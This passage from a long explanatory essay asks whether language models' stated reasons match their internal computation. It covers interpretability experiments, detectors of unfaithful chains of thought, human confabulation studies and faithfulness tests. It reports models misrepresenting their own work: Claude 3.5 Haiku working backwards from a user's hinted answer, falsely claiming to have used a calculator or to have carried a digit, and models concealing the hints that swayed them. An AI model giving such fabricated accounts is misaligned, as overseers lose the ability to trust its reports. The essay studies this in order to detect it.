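An answer of 93 would count against the model's explanation. An answer of 83 would seem to support it, but 83 is also the sum of 31 and 52, so the swap might have copied too much of the source. Using 41+22 as the source avoids this problem, because the answer would still be 83 if the model carries and 93 if it uses two paths, but 63 if the swap copied the whole source.

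Lindsey and colleagues did publish a swap involving the feature for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9", but on a different prompt. The feature is also active in tables of astronomical measurements, columns of costs and academic citations. For one citation, to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicts the year of publication by in effect adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, to get 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

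This shows that the feature affects the last digit, but the result is consistent with both accounts. Both 6+9 and 9+9 carry a 1, so the carrying account predicts that the decade stays the same and the year becomes 1998. The two-path account also predicts 1998 if the rough estimate is later than 1993, since the estimate is then closer to 1998 than to 1988. Distinguishing the accounts would require exchanging a pair that carries for one that doesn't.

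The same problem could affect an average over many swaps. Of the 100 pairs of last digits, 45 produce a carry, so only about half of randomly chosen swaps change whether there is one. An algorithm that gets carrying wrong could still be fairly accurate overall. To check one step of an explanation, researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for the swaps on which that step makes a difference.

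An overseer could test the loan model in a similar way. Suppose the model writes that it compared the baker's monthly repayments of $2,050 with the baker's monthly income of $5,000. A second applicant also repays $2,050 but earns $10,250, so repayments take up 20% of income, compared with 41% for the baker. If the model computes this percentage and relies on it, copying it from the second application into the baker's should make approval more likely. If the model uses only the repayments, no block should behave like the percentage. Raising the income in the baker's application would be a simpler first test, but it would show only whether income matters, not whether the model combines the two figures.

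### How much freedom to give the mapping

A high accuracy is informative only if a wrong algorithm would have scored lower, which is not guaranteed. Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak conditions any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it perfectly.

One condition is that different inputs produce different activations at every layer. A sufficiently complicated map can then recover the whole input from an activation and compute what the algorithm would do with it. Another condition is that, at every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it. The map can then always supply an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. In effect, the map contains the algorithm, and the network only passes on the answer. Carrying and the two-path method both give 95 for 36+59, so researchers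 could confirm either one with a sufficiently complicated map.

The paper also reports experiments on whether such maps can be learned. One used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. The experiment tested it on four of the smaller models from the Pythia family of language models, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task. Yet when φ was a flexible neural network, accuracy was perfect at every model size before any training, when the parameters were random. These untrained models could not complete the sentences and had not learned the algorithm in any sense.

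A second experiment used a small network that takes two pairs of inputs and outputs "true" when both pairs match or neither does. Under a simple map, the accuracy for an algorithm that compares each pair separately fell sharply at the third layer, which suggested that the comparison results were easiest to find in earlier layers. Under a flexible map, the drop disappeared. The choice of map can therefore change researchers' conclusions about where a step takes place, as well as whether it takes place.

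The most common reply is to allow only simple maps. The original distributed alignment search uses rotations of the activations, which are linear maps, and the theorem does not apply to these. In the Pythia experiment, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the largest model was fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly along with the model's ability to do the task. But this reply assumes that networks encode information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some concepts are encoded in other ways, so a linear test could reject a true explanation that depends on such a concept. They see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

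Another reply is that the theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs. The paper describes the map in its proof as an extreme case of overfitting. This is a fair limit on the theorem, but it does not fully answer the experiments, in which the flexible maps worked on inputs held back from training. Inputs of a noticeably different kind would be a more demanding test.

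Researchers had a similar argument about probes, since a powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the model. They never settled it, but some of their precautions apply here too. One is to repeat the analysis on a network with random parameters. If the algorithm fits that network just as well, the fit comes from the map rather than from anything the original network learned. It also helps to test the rival algorithm with the same kind of map, and to fix the interpretation before seeing the results. In the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers named and grouped the features before measuring the effects of changing them. The names could still be wrong, but the researchers could not choose them to fit the results, which is the kind of freedom Sutter and colleagues exploit.

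### A square root, a guess and a hint

Unlike the explanation of 36+59, which came after the answer, a chain of thought comes first, so the steps a model writes down can affect the result. Lindsey and colleagues looked at three cases in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out its reasoning on a maths problem before answering.

In the faithful case, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. It wrote that it took the square root of 64, and the graph shows that it did.

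The other two problems involved the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot work out directly. In one of them, it claimed to have used a calculator. It had no calculator, so an overseer could reject this claim without looking inside the model. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, and the researchers concluded that the model was probably guessing. They could not rule out a computation that their method misses, such as one that favours certain digits because cosines are more often close to 1 or −1 than to 0.

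In the remaining case, the user said that they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model had to find the cosine and then multiply it by 5. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied this by 5, and arrived at the user's answer. In the graph, the 0.8 comes from the user's 4 and from the 5 that the model was about to multiply by:

4 ÷ 5 = 0.8

The model had therefore worked backwards from the answer and presented the result as a step towards it. If the angle is in radians, the real cosine is about 0.755, so someone who checked only the value would have found a modest error but not its cause.

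The researchers tested this account by suppressing groups of features. Suppressing the features for "4 divided by 5 gives 0.8", or those for saying 8, made the model less likely to begin its value with an 8. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 also moved it away from 0.8. The researchers then changed the user's suggested answer. In the cosine problem, the model's reasoning ended at whatever answer the user gave. In the square-root problem, the model always found that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the correct answer, though it sometimes wavered along the way.

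Changing the hint requires no access to the model's internals and is enough to show that the hint determined the answer. The graph shows how it did so. Because the two kinds of evidence support each other, the case here is stronger than one based on a graph alone.

The case also shows that checking whether the written steps affect the answer is not enough. Once the model had written 0.8, it could use that number in the multiplication, and a different number might well have produced a different answer. A test that altered the written step could therefore find that the answer depended on it, even though the reasoning misrepresents where the 0.8 came from.

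The paper lists several limits. The problems were artificial, and the researchers had a clear idea of what they would find, which an auditor often would not. The graph also doesn't show why the model paid attention to the hint. The researchers suggest looking for internal signs of unfaithful reasoning that recur across many prompts and that an automatic classifier could use.

### Automatic comparison of text and computation

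Several groups have since built classifiers of this kind. These classifiers learn from examples of faithful and unfaithful reasoning, and many use those in *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). *FaithCoT-Bench* contains more than 1,000 chains of thought by four language models, on questions about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. Two experts judged whether each chain was faithful. They discussed their disagreements, discarded cases they could not resolve, and ended up agreeing very closely.

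The experts judged faithfulness from signs in the text and did not look inside the models, whose internal reasoning, according to the paper, cannot be observed. They looked for signs that a model had built its reasoning around an answer it had already chosen, or that its steps did not connect with the question or the answer. The most common sign was a skipped step (24%), followed by one-sided selection of evidence (20%). The experts judged faithfulness separately from correctness. In 185 cases they found the reasoning unfaithful although the answer was right, and in 189 they found it faithful although the answer was wrong.

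Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, trained a detector called CIE-Scorer on these labels. Tracing a full graph for a long chain of thought is expensive, so CIE-Scorer selects a few tokens in each sentence. It favours tokens about which the model was uncertain, and tokens that would have changed what followed if the model had written something else. It traces a small attribution graph for each sentence and condenses the graph into a list of numbers. It then makes a second list for the same sentence by averaging the model's activations over its words. A distance, *s*, measures how much the two sets of lists differ, both in their contents and in how the sentences relate to one another. Training minimises

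(1 − *y*) × *s* + *y* × max(0, *m* − *s*)

where *y* is 1 if the experts called the reasoning unfaithful and 0 if they called it faithful. This makes the distance small for reasoning that the experts accepted, and pushes it up to at least *m* for reasoning that they rejected.

The detector learns whichever notion of distance best reproduces the experts' opinions, and even its representation of the text comes from the model's activations. The distance therefore isn't an independent measure of whether the text matches the computation. A large distance also doesn't show which statement is false, whereas the addition graph showed that "carried the 1" was.

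CIE-Scorer agreed with the experts on between 69% and 78% of the chains of thought in each subject, which is better than the other methods it was compared with. But in mathematics it may have done no better than a detector that called everything faithful. The experts had called only 22% of Llama 3.1's answers to the mathematics questions unfaithful, so such a detector would have been right 78% of the time if the test examples had the same mix. The paper's two tables of results differ on which scores belong to mathematics and which to biology, but CIE-Scorer's accuracy in mathematics is no higher than 78% in either.

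The comparison also leaves out the strongest method from the original benchmark, a language model that reads the whole chain of thought and judges its faithfulness. On the logic questions, this judge had an F1 score of 77.7, against 60.8 for CIE-Scorer. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are labelled unfaithful with the share of unfaithful cases that the method flags, and 100 is perfect. On the questions about misconceptions, CIE-Scorer was slightly ahead, at 71.5 against 69.7. A judge that reads the text could be expected to do well here, since the labels also came from readers of the text.

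A similarity between two internal states can be misleading in its own right. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared a model's activations when it answered a question directly with its activations when it answered after writing out its reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that were active in both cases, then removed these shared features and measured the effect on the direct answer:

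Δ*p* = probability of the answer − probability of the answer without the shared features

Removing the shared features usually had a much larger effect than removing the same number of other active features. But the degree of overlap barely predicted the size of the effect. When an example's overlap was above the median, its Δ*p* was also above the median 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the shared features that affected the answer had no counterpart in the written reasoning. Anyone using a detector based on resemblance should therefore check it with interventions before treating its score as evidence of what caused a decision.

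VERITAS, a more recent detector, represents the model's internal computation in words. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) use the activations at each layer to estimate which words the model is disposed to say later. They look for words that distinguish faithful from unfaithful reasoning about the same question, then train a simple classifier on how strongly the activations favour these words at different layers and stages of the reasoning. The words that indicate faithful reasoning include "text", "provided" and "assess", which suggest attention to the question.

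Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's success rates on faithful and on unfaithful reasoning, so calling everything faithful scores only 0.5. Across five sets of questions, VERITAS averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.749 using activations from Qwen3-4B and 0.737 using those from Llama-3.1-8B. The best alternatives averaged 0.655 and 0.644. VERITAS scored lowest on the biology questions, between 0.60 and 0.64.

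VERITAS feeds a question and its finished chain of thought into Qwen3 or Llama and records that model's activations as it reads them. Often a different model wrote the text. Qwen3-4B wrote none of the reasoning in FaithCoT-Bench, so in those tests the detector examined one model's activations on another model's text. Good results there show that reasoning that experts call unfaithful has a recognisable effect on a model that reads it, but they cannot show that the detector found the computation behind the original answer. CIE-Scorer avoids this problem because it traces the same model that wrote the reasoning.

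All of these results are limited by the labels, which record what two experts think of a text. A detector that agreed perfectly with FaithCoT-Bench would predict those judgments. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of 36+59 skips no steps, contains no contradictions and leads to the right answer, so experts using these criteria would probably have called it faithful. A detector trained on their labels would learn to accept the account's false claim about carrying. Shen, Wang and colleagues recognise this limitation and propose using interventions and studies of model internals to check whether their signs of unfaithfulness match the process that produced the answer.

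VERITAS also used a benchmark called BonaFide, whose labels have a firmer basis. Each question comes with a misleading hint that points to a wrong answer, and the benchmark includes only cases where the model gave that answer. This makes it reasonable to assume that the hint influenced the model, especially if the wrong answer would be hard to reach by chance. The reasoning counts as faithful if it mentions the hint, and unfaithful if it omits the hint or attributes the answer to an invented source. VERITAS did best on this set, scoring 0.85 with Qwen3's activations and 0.88 with Llama's.

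Researchers can use these labels to show that an explanation left out a cause, but not that the steps it included took place. A chain of thought that mentioned the hint and then described an invented calculation would still count as faithful. To check the calculation, researchers would need to derive predictions from its steps and test them on the same model.

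## What people's explanations of their own choices show

Psychologists could not trace the brain's computation, so they tested people's explanations by setting up choices whose causes they partly controlled and then asking people why they had chosen as they did. Many of the answers were wrong, although the people seemed sincere. An explanation that someone makes up without drawing on the real process and without meaning to deceive is called a confabulation.

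### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a survey in which 52 passers-by chose the best-quality pair from four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewers suggested it might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it. The researchers had been testing whether the smell of the garments made a difference and hadn't expected position to have an effect.

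In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then named the first example they thought of in various categories. Learning "ocean–moon" made students more likely to name Tide as a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share who gave the expected word rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

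People also credited things that had no effect. Some students read an episode from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* with a description of a baby's messy crib, and others read it without. The description made no detectable difference to how moving they found the episode, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the episode's impact.

Nisbett and Wilson think that people usually explain a choice by judging what would plausibly lead to it, using theories they share with others in their culture, rather than by remembering how they made it. If so, someone who never faced the choice should give much the same explanation. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a job application that varied in five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee during the interview. Participants judged the applicant and then said how much each detail had influenced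 them. Outsiders who had not read the application guessed how such details would influence their own judgements. The table shows correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Judgement | Participants' reports and the real effects | Participants' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
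| How much they liked the applicant | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants were very accurate about what influenced their judgements of intelligence, but so were the outsiders, whose guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the real effects. Everyone knows that good academic results suggest intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose counting a correct report as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

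### Split-brain patients

Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga spent decades studying these patients. Weber State University's *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject* describes the best-known test. The left hemisphere, which controls speech and the right hand, saw a picture of a chicken's foot. The right hemisphere, which controls the left hand, saw a snow scene. Both hemispheres could see a row of cards, and each hand pointed to the card that matched its hemisphere's picture. The right hand chose a chicken and the left a shovel.

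The experimenter then asked why the left hand was pointing to the shovel. Only the left hemisphere could answer, and it had not seen the snow. The patient replied at once that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. This reason fits all the information the left hemisphere had, but it is not why the hand chose the shovel.

The evidence comes from only a dozen or so people, according to Discover's *the last of the split brain patients*. Their operation also removed the usual route for the information to reach the speaking hemisphere. The test shows that a brain can produce a fluent reason without any information about the real one, but not how often this happens in people who haven't had the operation.

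### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested people with intact brains. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of each participant's trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. The researchers excluded two people who saw how the trick worked, which left 354 swapped choices to analyse.

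Participants noticed 46 of the swaps (13%) as they happened. The total was no more than 26%, even including every swap they identified in interviews afterwards. Participants were no better at noticing when the two faces looked very different. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted such a swap.

The researchers compared the reasons people gave for swapped and ordinary choices. Raters who didn't know which were which found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty, and people were no more likely to be lost for words after a swap. Some reasons were plainly false, because they cited something only the rejected face had. In the paper's example, a participant picks a blonde woman and then explains the choice by citing her dark hair. Other reasons still described the original choice. For example, someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had chosen her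 because she smiled.

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present this method as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work. It extends that work because a swapped photograph can show that one person's explanation is false, while the earlier studies mostly showed that a group's explanations left out a cause.

Forgetting doesn't seem to cause choice blindness. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014), researchers secretly altered people's sympathy ratings. Most people could still reproduce their original rating, whether or not they had noticed the change. In *The right face at the wrong place* (2024), Vogel, Hall and colleagues found that people also make the opposite mistake, confidently rejecting an outcome they had wanted if they had reached it through the wrong action.

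Johansson and colleagues suggest that ordinary explanations may be mostly confabulated too, since they sound the same as the false ones. But the similarity shows only that nobody can tell the two apart by their wording. In the swapped trials, the experimenter also gave people misleading evidence about what they had chosen, which rarely happens in daily life.

### When people do know

Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, object that Nisbett and Wilson defined causes in a way that made them impossible for participants to detect. The experimenters knew that "ocean–moon" had an effect because they compared students who had learned it with students who hadn't, a comparison no student could make. An effect on a group is also weak evidence about any one member. If learning the pairs raised the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%, about half the students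 who gave those answers would have given them anyway. "My mother uses Tide" may have been a true and complete explanation of those students' answers.

The stocking result is harder to dismiss because the four pairs were identical, so anyone who cited a difference in knit or weave was wrong, even if position had not affected their own choice. Still, an interviewer who asks which pair is best implies that they differ. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that pressure of this kind, to respond as an experiment seems to expect, could account for Nisbett and Wilson's data. Nisbett and Wilson accept that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

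Smith and Miller also reanalysed the job-application data and found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own mental processes. They recommend asking when people have such access rather than whether they have it at all.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that people can report what they are attending to, because short-term memory holds it for a few seconds. To answer questions about anything else, they have to retrieve the information from long-term memory or infer an answer. Someone thinking aloud while solving a puzzle is mostly reporting, but someone asked "you took more electric shock than average, why do you suppose you did?" can only theorise, since their memory of the experiment contains no comparison with the average. Practice also makes some steps automatic, so people stop attending to them and can't report them.

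Reports of the first kind can be very reliable. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, which Ericsson and Simon describe, people stated the rule they were following on each trial and put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. The stated rules matched what people did, but the experiment doesn't show that people knew how they had arrived at those rules.

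Both sides discuss an experiment from 1931 in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. After they were stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third said the hint had helped. Maier had first shown some people a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord, and all of them credited it and denied that the real hint had played any role. This supports Nisbett and Wilson, because the useless hint looks more like the solution. But Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who remembered reaching the solution in more than one step also reported the hint. Those who didn't mention it said the answer had come all at once, so they may have had no intermediate steps to remember.

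### Mixing memory with feedback

People's reports can also combine real information about a choice with outside clues. In *People confabulate with high confidence* (Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider, 2021), 30 people looked at overlapping images of a face and a spiral and decided which to concentrate on. Software estimated their choice from electrical signals recorded at the scalp. They then saw a feedback picture, which on 75% of trials showed the object the software had detected and on the rest showed the other object. Participants, who knew this feedback could be misleading, then reported which object they had chosen and how confident they were.

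Their reports matched the software's estimate 71% of the time after honest feedback and 57% of the time after false feedback. People were more likely to go along with false feedback when their brain signals had favoured one object only weakly or inconsistently. Confidence was also misleading:

| Feedback | Confident reports that matched | Unconfident reports that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 58% |
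| False | 46% | 66% |

But the software made mistakes. In training trials, where the researchers told people which object to attend to, it was right about 78% of the time. So some of the "false" feedback must have been correct, and the researchers would have counted people who confidently agreed with it as confabulating. This may explain part of the reversal in confidence. It doesn't explain the fall from 71% to 57%, because the researchers chose the false-feedback trials before the experiment began, so the software's mistakes should have affected both kinds of trial equally.

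### How far the comparison with models goes

In all these experiments, researchers could recognise a false explanation only because they had independent evidence. They had arranged the stockings, kept the chosen photograph or recorded the brain signals. An overseer who reads a model's explanation needs similar evidence, and should give no weight to how fluent or confident the explanation sounds. Nisbett and Wilson's stricter standard also applies to models. Someone at the bank could read the baker's application and the decision, and guess that the debts were the reason. If such guesses are as accurate as the model's explanations over many applications, the explanations are no evidence that the model has access to its own process.

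Barez and colleagues describe tests on two early models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, in which the right answers to a set of multiple-choice questions were always in the same position. The models often went on to pick the option in that position but, like the people choosing stockings, gave other reasons. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally that observers of both people and models can mistake words that accompany a process for a report on it.

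The people choosing stockings gave their reasons afterwards, when the reasons could no longer affect the choice, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer. That makes it more like thinking aloud, but the two still differ. Ericsson and Simon hold that thinking aloud leaves a person's thinking largely unchanged if they only put into words what they are already attending to, while a model's written steps can help produce its answer. Those steps can still misrepresent what came before them, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku got a cosine of 0.8 by working backwards from a user's answer. A model's attention steps also aren't attention in Ericsson and Simon's sense, because moving information doesn't by itself make it available for the model to report.

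Another difference is that people explain themselves with theories about people, which are often right. Models learn the same theories from human text, but the theories may not fit a model at all. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said it had carried the 1 when it hadn't. A model might likewise cite the baker's debts because a loan officer would, whether or not the debts affected its decision.

Models are easier to test than people in one respect. Nobody can put a shopper back in front of the stockings with no memory of having chosen, which is why Nisbett and Wilson had to compare groups. A developer can run a model again with the same parameters and random choices, and change only the baker's postcode in the input. Rerunning the model this way largely answers Smith and Miller's objection, since it tests what made a difference to a single decision. An outside auditor may not be able to control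 the random choices, and would then have to compare many runs of each version. Researchers can also repeat the photograph trick in text by replacing a model's answer in the transcript with one it did not give, then asking why it gave that answer.

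## How far a model's stated reasons can be trusted

Most tests of a model's stated reasons try to establish whether the written reasoning produced the answer or the model wrote it to fit an answer it was going to give anyway.

Suppose the loan model writes that it should reject the baker's application because repayments take up 41% of the baker's income, which is too much. If this reasoning produced the decision, a lower percentage could have led to approval. If the model had already decided to reject the baker because of the district, it would have done so at 20% too and given another reason.

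Reasoning that fits an answer chosen in advance can still be correct, and the same text can both justify that answer and contribute to the model's later steps. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a user's proposed answer to get 0.8 as the value of a cosine, then used that value in its next step.

### Planting a cue

In the most common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask the question again with a hint added, such as a line saying that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it:

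acknowledgement rate = (switches to the hinted option where the reasoning mentions the hint) ÷ (all switches to the hinted option)

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), their cues included opinions attributed to an authority and patterns in the position of the right answers. The cues swayed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning never mentioned them.

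*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer, so length is not evidence that a model has disclosed what influenced it. When reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, made models exploit hints more often, they still mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

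Young ran the same six kinds of hint on 12 models with downloadable weights and found 10,276 cases where a hint had influenced the answer. How often a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. But three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall acknowledgement rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than they would by chance. A model might write "the expert says B, but let me check" and then argue for B on other grounds, and judges could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as acknowledging the hint.

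The result also depends on which text an overseer reads. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it when they answer. A more mundane explanation is that final answers are short and omit most things, and that a keyword search counts any repetition of the hint as an admission. Under either explanation, an overseer who reads only the final answer will usually see no mention of the hint.

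An acknowledgement rate of 25% covers only cases where a planted hint changed the answer, so it does not show that 75% of a model's reasoning is false. Models may be less likely to acknowledge such hints than other influences on their answers. The rate also varies with the kind of hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, working on logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

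Outside experiments, nobody plants the cue, and an overseer may not know what to look for. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks's hiring study, comes closer to that situation because the cue the models left out of their stated reasons was an applicant's apparent race or gender, which real résumés often reveal.

### Asking the same question in opposed forms

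In another test, which needs no cue, researchers ask a model whether the Rhine is longer than the Danube and then, in a separate conversation, whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine. If the model argues for "yes" both times, its answers contradict each other, so facts about the rivers can't have settled both.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model may rationalise contradictory answers even when the prompt contains no explicit hint, as Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) note in *Catching rationalization in the act*. This makes it harder to dismiss the planted-cue results as a product of strange prompts.

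A single contradiction could be an accident because a model's output is partly random, so researchers have to ask each version many times and look for a consistent tendency. Even then, the test doesn't show which of the two arguments is bad or what influenced the answer. It also misses any bias that is consistent across both versions. For example, a model that favoured the Danube for some irrelevant reason would pass, because its answers, no and then yes, wouldn't contradict each other.

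The paired loan applications in which Claude Sonnet 4 treated the same debt ratio differently worked similarly. Either explanation would have looked fine by itself.

### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

Researchers can also change the reasoning while keeping the question the same. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut short, reworded or inserted mistakes into Claude models' chains of thought and checked whether the answers changed. According to Young, how much the answers depended on the text varied substantially by task.

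In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) took questions that small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models had answered correctly. They replaced each model's reasoning with either three dots or a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. The models seldom changed their answer when the reasoning was removed, and often kept it when the altered reasoning contradicted it.

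Larger models also write many reasoning steps they don't need. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 paper which found that 30% to 60% of leading open models' steps on benchmark maths questions had minimal effect on the answer. Removing half the steps barely hurt performance. A 2024 paper from New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of readable reasoning. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, compares chains of thought to words people mumble to jog their memory, when the choice of words barely matters. The researchers Quanta interviewed accepted that such findings, especially those from small models, may not apply to the newest models.

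When editing a model's stated reasoning doesn't change its answer, the result is hard to interpret. A model that recognises a planted mistake and still gives the right answer is doing what most people would want, but Cox and colleagues point out that this would count as unfaithful, because the answer no longer follows from the text. A model may also be able to recover a deleted step from the steps around it, which could leave its answer unchanged.

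If the answer changes, the written reasoning affected it, but that reasoning may still be wrong about where its contents came from, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's was with the cosine.

For the loan model, an auditor could change "41%" to "14%" halfway through the reasoning and let the model continue. If it then approves the loan, the written figure had some effect on the decision. If it still rejects the baker, the auditor should read the rest of the reasoning to see whether the model corrected the figure from the application or gave another reason for the rejection.

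### Finding the answer before the reasoning

If a model has settled on an answer before it starts to write, its activations may show this. Cox and colleagues trained probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt, the colon at the end of "Let's think step by step:". Each question had two possible answers, such as whether "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is a plausible sentence about sport. To build a probe, they averaged the activations that preceded each answer and subtracted one average from the other. They then scored each new activation by how closely it aligned with the resulting direction.

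The table gives their results for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC of the probe before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 75.2% | 87.0% | 1.000 |
| Logical deduction | 78.4% | 88.6% | 0.778 |
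| Judging social behaviour | 87.0% | 86.4% | 0.998 |
| Judging sentences about sport | 79.6% | 87.0% | 0.961 |

The probes did worst on logical deduction in all five models, and this was also the task where written reasoning generally helped most. The models probably worked those answers out as they wrote. The anachronisms task is harder to explain, because reasoning raised accuracy by 12 points, yet the probe predicted the final answers almost perfectly before the model had written any reasoning. So the probe can't just have been detecting the answer the model would have given without reasoning. The prompts may explain part of the gap, since their worked examples included reasoning in one condition but not in the other.

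Prediction alone doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds, so Cox and colleagues also steered the models along the probe's direction. They report that this flipped the answer in over half of cases. Steering in random directions also flipped many answers, particularly in the smaller models. This is unsurprising, because a model so damaged that it can only guess will get half of all yes-or-no questions wrong. But steering along the probe's direction always had a larger effect.

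When steering produced a wrong answer, the models often invented false premises to support it. At other times they stated true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow, which suggests that steering can affect the answer without first changing the argument. However, the researchers steered every token the models wrote, including the answer, so the experiment shows that the direction influences the answer, but not that a model had fixed its answer before it began writing. Steering flipped few answers in a model trained to reason at length.

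Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed the answer through the whole chain of thought in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. At many points in the text, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

- A probe read the model's activations so far.
- The researchers cut the reasoning off and made the model answer at once.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer it had settled on, if any.

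When the probe can predict the answer well before Gemini can, the model is writing as though it were still deciding. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. They measure it by how differently the two accuracies rise:

performativity = average of |slope of the probe's accuracy − slope of the monitor's accuracy|

A score near 0 means that the text reveals the answer at about the same rate as the activations do.

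| Model | MMLU (general knowledge) | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On MMLU, the probe did well from the start and had little room to improve, while the monitor needed more of the text to make its predictions. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe assigned over 90% confidence to option B from the first step, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a Python question, by contrast, the model leaned towards an answer that suited Python 2, then moved away from it after identifying the question as one about Python 3. The probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

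Much of the text on the easier questions was also unnecessary for getting the answer. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, and took the probe's prediction as the answer, they kept 97% of the model's performance on MMLU and used 68% fewer tokens.

Early confidence doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning served no purpose, though. A person who is fairly sure of an answer may still check it and be prepared to change it. To find out whether the model was checking its answer, researchers would have to give it a reason to change that answer partway through.

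Boppana and colleagues also looked at moments when a model backtracks, reconsiders or announces a realisation. Their abstract says these occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts, but the figures for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU show a smaller difference than that suggests. Such moments made up 2.0% of steps when the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5% otherwise. They also did not find a consistent order between a shift in the probe's prediction and a change of mind in the text. An overseer should therefore treat "Wait, let me reconsider" as only some evidence of real uncertainty.

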